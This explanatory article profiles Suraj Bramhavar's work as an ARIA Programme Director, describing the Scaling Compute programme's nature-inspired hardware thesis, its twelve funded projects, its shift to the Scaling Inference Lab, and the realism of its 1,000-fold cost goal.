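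Capital One's announcement did not name either founder, so it is not evidence that Bramhavar went with the team. He had been chief technology officer from the company's early days, with Chou as chief executive. The last dated record of his technical work there is a January 2023 patent application for a scheduler that sets limits for each process and allocates resources to meet them. *Automated globally optimized resource allocator and scheduler* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists him as a co-inventor. The Org describes him as a board member and technical adviser at Sync alongside his job at ARIA, but gives no date for the change of role.

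## What has he done as a Programme Director at ARIA?

Bramhavar joined ARIA in September 2023 to look for cheaper kinds of AI hardware. In just over a year, he wrote the case for the Scaling Compute programme, launched it and assembled 12 research projects. The programme began with parts for machines that train AI models and has since expanded to testing complete systems that run these models.

ARIA funds research that is likely to fail but could have very large benefits. The UK government formally established it in January 2023, modelled it partly on the US agency DARPA, and committed £800 million to it, according to PublicTechnology's *Government R&D unit unveils £42m project to ‘redefine’ computing*. ARIA takes no equity in spin-out companies and no rights to the inventions it funds, as The Next Web's *UK looks to nature to train AI at 0.1% of the cost* (2024) reported.

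ARIA appoints scientists and engineers as Programme Directors, usually for three years with a possible two-year extension. Each director chooses a field, proposes a programme and publishes the proposal for comment. Once ARIA approves a budget, the director decides how to fund research teams and can cut projects that aren't working.

Nearly 400 people applied to join the first group of directors. The application form began by asking what they would do with up to £50 million. ARIA's *Introducing our Programme Directors* (2023) names Bramhavar among the eight chosen. It places his Intel job before Lincoln Laboratory and credits him with helping to turn silicon photonics from a research effort into a business worth more than $1 billion. That sum, like Intel's shipment figures, covers the whole business.

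He explained in ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) why he took the job. Running a company based on his government-funded research had shown him the trade-offs between long-term impact and near-term profit, and ARIA offered more creative freedom. At ARIA he could use public money to return to the kind of unusual hardware that Sync Computing had given up.

### The case for copying nature

In November 2023, Bramhavar published his programme thesis, *Unlocking AI compute hardware at 1/1000th the cost* (Bramhavar, 2023). He argued that the usual ways of improving computers had become too expensive, and that natural systems show much more efficient computing is possible. These systems typically don't separate memory from computation. They also tolerate noise, use more than two values, and run without a clock that divides time into steps. Brain-inspired chips had mostly copied only the first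 of these features, and he wanted to combine them all.

His simplest example is addition. A digital computer adds two numbers with transistors arranged as logic gates. But if two electric currents represent the numbers, joining their wires to a third wire is enough, because the third carries the sum of the two currents.

Resistors extend the idea to multiplication. The current through a resistor equals the voltage across it times its conductance, which measures how easily it lets current through. Suppose that voltages V₁ and V₂ feed a single wire, held at zero volts, through resistors with conductances G₁ and G₂. The wire then carries

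I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂

With conductances of 2 and 3 and voltages of 4 and 1, the current is 11. A grid of resistors does many such sums at once, which multiplies the voltages by a matrix. Matrix multiplication is the basic operation of AI chips. The resistors also store the matrix, so the machine doesn't have to fetch it from a separate memory. The crossbar in Lincoln's oscillator computer combined signals in much the same way.

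The drawback is limited precision, because the answer is only as exact as the circuit's control of its currents. Bramhavar replied that AI models need less precision than engineers once thought, citing a digital chip that used 4-bit numbers, which have only 16 possible values. He also cited designs for analog and optical multipliers with projected efficiency gains of more than 1,000 times.

He named two more operations that physics might speed up. One was matrix inversion, which some physical systems can approximate by settling into a low-energy state, much as an Ising machine does. He acknowledged that nobody had yet compared working hardware for this with digital alternatives. The other operation was Monte Carlo sampling, which explores a problem by trying random possibilities. Digital computers do extra work to produce random numbers, even though every circuit already contains noise.

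### Why training came first

The 2023 thesis left open which tasks the programme should focus on. After workshops and public comments, Bramhavar chose training, the process of setting an AI model's parameters. He explained in an update to the thesis that most AI hardware research already concerned inference, or running the trained model, but that what AI can do depends on people's ability to train it.

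He gave the economic argument in a 2024 interview with Dina Genkina for *Fixing the Future*, a podcast from the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He said a leading AI researcher had to either join a large technology company with enough computers or raise £100 million from an investor. The cost of training therefore determined who could do the research and which problems they worked on. He also worried that AI relied on a narrow set of algorithms and an even narrower set of hardware, which was already in short supply.

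Algorithms and hardware also reinforce each other, because researchers write algorithms for the chips they have and engineers design chips for the algorithms already in use. The standard training method, backpropagation, starts from the error in a network's output and works backwards to adjust the parameters. Bramhavar said that no alternative works as well, but that its success comes partly from how well it suits graphics processors. He wanted to fund algorithms and hardware together, so that an algorithm that runs badly on today's chips could still be tested fairly.

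### The 12 projects

ARIA launched Scaling Compute on 12 March 2024 with £42 million. By October, when it announced the projects, the budget was nearly £50 million. ARIA gave no reason for the increase. Tech.eu's *Fractile receives £5M from ARIA Scaling Compute programme* (2024) reported one award, worth about a tenth of the total.

ARIA's *A deep dive on Scaling Compute* (2024) describes the projects in three groups.

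| Group | Lead organisation | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Imec | Simulating AI training, including the cost of making the chips |
| Simulation | Imperial College London, with Edinburgh and Cambridge | Mapping large AI models onto detailed models of hardware |
| Networking | Alphawave Semi | Faster connections between electronics and optical links |
| Networking | University of Oxford | New network designs and links between chips |
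| New ways to compute | Cornell University | Training algorithms for imprecise analog hardware |
| New ways to compute | Fractile | Analog matrix multiplication inside memory |
| New ways to compute | King's College London | Brain-inspired circuits and training without backpropagation |
| New ways to compute | KU Leuven | Ising machines made from standard chip circuits |
| New ways to compute | Normal Computing | Matrix inversion with coupled oscillators |
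| New ways to compute | Rain AI | Larger networks trained by minimising energy |
| New ways to compute | Rain AI | Networks of resistors that minimise energy |
| New ways to compute | Signaloid | Matrix inversion on a chip that calculates with probability distributions |

The KU Leuven and Normal Computing projects closely resemble the oscillator computer that Bramhavar worked on at Lincoln. But a third of the programme's projects concern simulation and networking, which he thought other funders had neglected. Designers of unconventional hardware have no equivalent of the tools that digital chip designers use to predict accurately how a circuit will perform. They may therefore manufacture a chip before finding out that it doesn't help the whole system.

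ARIA favoured designs that existing chip factories could make. It called some proposals on new memory materials and optical computing excellent but did not fund them. This made the funded projects easier to manufacture at scale but excluded some of the more radical departures from current hardware.

### From training to inference

Training soon looked like a less secure choice. OpenAI released models that improve their answers by computing more when a user asks a question, which shifts some demand from training to inference. The Chinese company DeepSeek then showed how much the cost of training on existing chips could fall with better algorithms.

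In *Moving Targets in AI*, Bramhavar (2025) admitted that the programme had failed to predict how important this repeated inference would become. The original target covered only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. He now also counted fine-tuning and repeated inference as valuable forms of training, each with different hardware needs.

He asked the research teams whether to replace the cost target with a technical one, such as operations per watt. They overwhelmingly preferred cost, because technical specifications miss much of what makes hardware useful. ARIA kept the cost target and decided to hire a team to measure every quarter what current AI models cost to run on the latest commercial hardware. That work runs from May 2025 until the programme ends in autumn 2027.

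The larger change came in February 2026 with the Scaling Inference Lab, a testbed where new AI hardware runs real workloads in complete systems. CommonAI (2026), which operates the lab, said that inference accounts for most of AI's computing cost and energy use. Bramhavar said that reaching the 1,000-fold goal meant moving "from theory to delivery".

The Lab will also give start-ups somewhere to show that a better chip or network link works with the rest of an AI system. They have nowhere to do this now because large companies sell AI hardware as closed systems. Each rack will contain one unproven technology and run AI models for actual users, and ARIA plans a new rack every six months.

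Four groups of machines, or clusters, have partners so far:

- Quettaflop AI is testing whether cheaper and older graphics processors can run models well when each handles one stage of the work, like stations on an assembly line.
- Callosum is combining different kinds of processor and assigning each the work that suits it.
- Oriole Networks is working on optical switches that can change the connections between chips in nanoseconds.
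- Lumai is supplying servers that do some of their calculations with light.

The Lumai cluster adds optical computing, which the programme had left out in 2024. Bramhavar justifies the Lab by arguing that most of the industry pursues maximum performance with tightly integrated, proprietary machines, and that low-power chips with better networking and software and open interfaces could reduce costs faster.

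Reports of ARIA's spending on the Lab differ because CommonAI announced an initial grant of £16 million within a total commitment of £50 million. In its latest statement, ARIA puts its share at £50 million, with another £20 million from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. ARIA's £50 million roughly doubled the Scaling Compute budget to nearly £100 million. The department's money came through the government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* of June 2026, which describes a wider shift from centralised training towards more distributed and specialised computing.

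ARIA's description of the goal has also changed. In 2024 the target was to reduce the cost of training large-scale AI, but in September 2026 ARIA described the original target as reducing the cost of running it.

### How realistic is a 1,000-fold reduction?

ARIA put the cost of training the largest models at more than £100 million in 2024. A thousandth of £100 million is £100,000, which a university department might afford. The programme's formal baseline was MLPerf, a set of standard tests of how quickly hardware can train or run particular AI models.

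Commercial hardware keeps improving in the meantime. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, found that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. At that rate, chips would become about five times more cost-effective after four years, 54 times after ten, and 1,000 times after about 17. So a machine that arrived in 2034 and was 1,000 times cheaper than those of 2024 would be only about 19 times cheaper than its competitors.

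Software is improving even faster. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated that better algorithms make AI inference about three times more efficient each year. If both trends continued, a given AI task would become 1,000 times cheaper in less than five years without any new kind of hardware. A fall in the price of AI therefore can't show that Scaling Compute has worked. The fair test is to run the same model on the new hardware and on the best commercial hardware of the day, as the Lab plans to do. Bramhavar says new hardware should either add to the gains from software or make new kinds of algorithm possible.

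He has been open about the technical obstacles. He told Genkina that designers of analog hardware often spend so many resources fighting noise that they lose the benefit of the analog approach. The connection between a new device and the digital parts around it can also cancel out the gains.

Suppose multiplication accounts for 90% of a machine's energy use and an analog circuit cuts that to zero. Memory, networking and signal conversion still use the other 10%, so the total falls only tenfold. A 1,000-fold reduction would require these remaining parts to use no more than a thousandth of the machine's original energy. This is a good reason for ARIA's move from separate components to whole systems, and Bramhavar expected that no single invention would be enough.

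He had no favourite technology either. When Genkina asked whether neuromorphic computing, which encodes information in spikes as nerve cells do, could deliver such large savings, he said he didn't know. In ARIA's *Introducing our R&D Creators + a deep dive on Scaling Compute* (2024), he said the human brain learns a million times more efficiently than computers. Even if that figure is right, engineers can infer from it only that efficient learning is possible, not how to design a machine that achieves it.

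Bramhavar told Genkina that by the end of the programme's four years he wanted to show a "viable path" to the goal, which others could follow over about a decade. He never promised a finished machine in that time. His aim is more plausible than a finished machine but harder to judge, because supporters could call many partial successes a viable path. Ilan Gur, ARIA's first chief executive and the founder of Activate, which had managed Bramhavar's fellowship, set a different test. He told Eric Gilliam, in *Inside ARIA, the UK's Bet to Build Scientific Revolutions*, that a successful product would often count as a loss for ARIA, because the agency wants to start entire industries.

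Outside critics have focused mainly on the agency. ETC Group (2026), which campaigns on the effects of new technologies, objected that ARIA is exempt from the UK's Freedom of Information Act, can award money without peer review, and encourages industrial ties that would ordinarily count as conflicts of interest. These objections matter for judging the programme's progress, because most reports on it come from ARIA and the companies it supports, but they don't address whether the 1,000-fold goal is technically possible. ARIA's chair has defended the high risk of failure as deliberate, telling MPs in evidence published by the UK Parliament that one success among the agency's programmes could be enough to change the world.

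### What the projects have produced

The clearest result so far is CN101, a working chip from Normal Computing. It uses random fluctuations in its calculations, whereas most chips spend energy suppressing them. According to ARIA's *March update* of 2026, the company created the chip in June 2025 and tested it successfully that August.

ARIA called CN101 the first step towards a 1,000-fold gain in energy efficiency, but gave no measurement of the energy it saves. ARIA also said that nobody yet knows how far the approach can scale or whether it will work for other AI models. CN101 was built for inference with models that generate images and video, so it does little to test the programme's original goal of cheaper training.

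Signaloid has also completed a chip design and sent it for manufacture, as AI Spectrum India's *Signaloid unveils new AI accelerator ASIC* reported. The company expected to deliver the first samples in the third quarter of 2026, and ARIA is due to receive systems based on the chip.

The most specific figures come from Lumai. In November 2026, Photonics Online's *ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab Deploys Lumai's Optical Compute Technology* carried the company's announcement that its servers would enter the Lab. Lumai says they could cost about a tenth as much to buy and run as conventional graphics processors. It also advertises at least 16 times better energy efficiency when its servers process a user's prompt and ordinary chips generate the answer. The Lab has yet to test these figures, and even if they are right, a tenfold saving is far short of a 1,000-fold one.

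### AI safety

Much cheaper computing could also make dangerous AI easier to build. In ARIA's *Scaling compute in the age of AI + taking inspiration from nature* (2023), an interviewer asked Bramhavar whether his work conflicted with that of David "davidad" Dalrymple, another Programme Director. Dalrymple worried about the risks of more computing power and wanted to use mathematics to certify that AI systems are safe for critical uses. Bramhavar welcomed that work and said if both programmes succeeded, society could ensure that AI was safe and transformative.

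His answer doesn't cover the possibility that cheap hardware arrives before reliable safety methods. If training a leading model cost £100,000 instead of £100 million, many more people could do it, including some whom nobody supervises. He sees this wider access as one of the programme's main benefits. Otherwise, he has publicly argued for Scaling Compute on the basis of cost, access and the supply of chips, and has said little about AI risk.

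### The end of his term

In September 2026, three years after Bramhavar arrived, ARIA still described him as Programme Director. It says he is approaching the end of his tenure, but has not given a leaving date or announced his next post.

ARIA is replacing Bramhavar with two people, a director who will run the Scaling Inference Lab and a Programme Director who will develop further programmes in nature-inspired computing. Applications for the Programme Director job have closed, and ARIA's next group of Programme Directors starts in May 2027. ARIA's short descriptions of the two jobs don't mention the 12 original projects, which may still be running when Bramhavar leaves.
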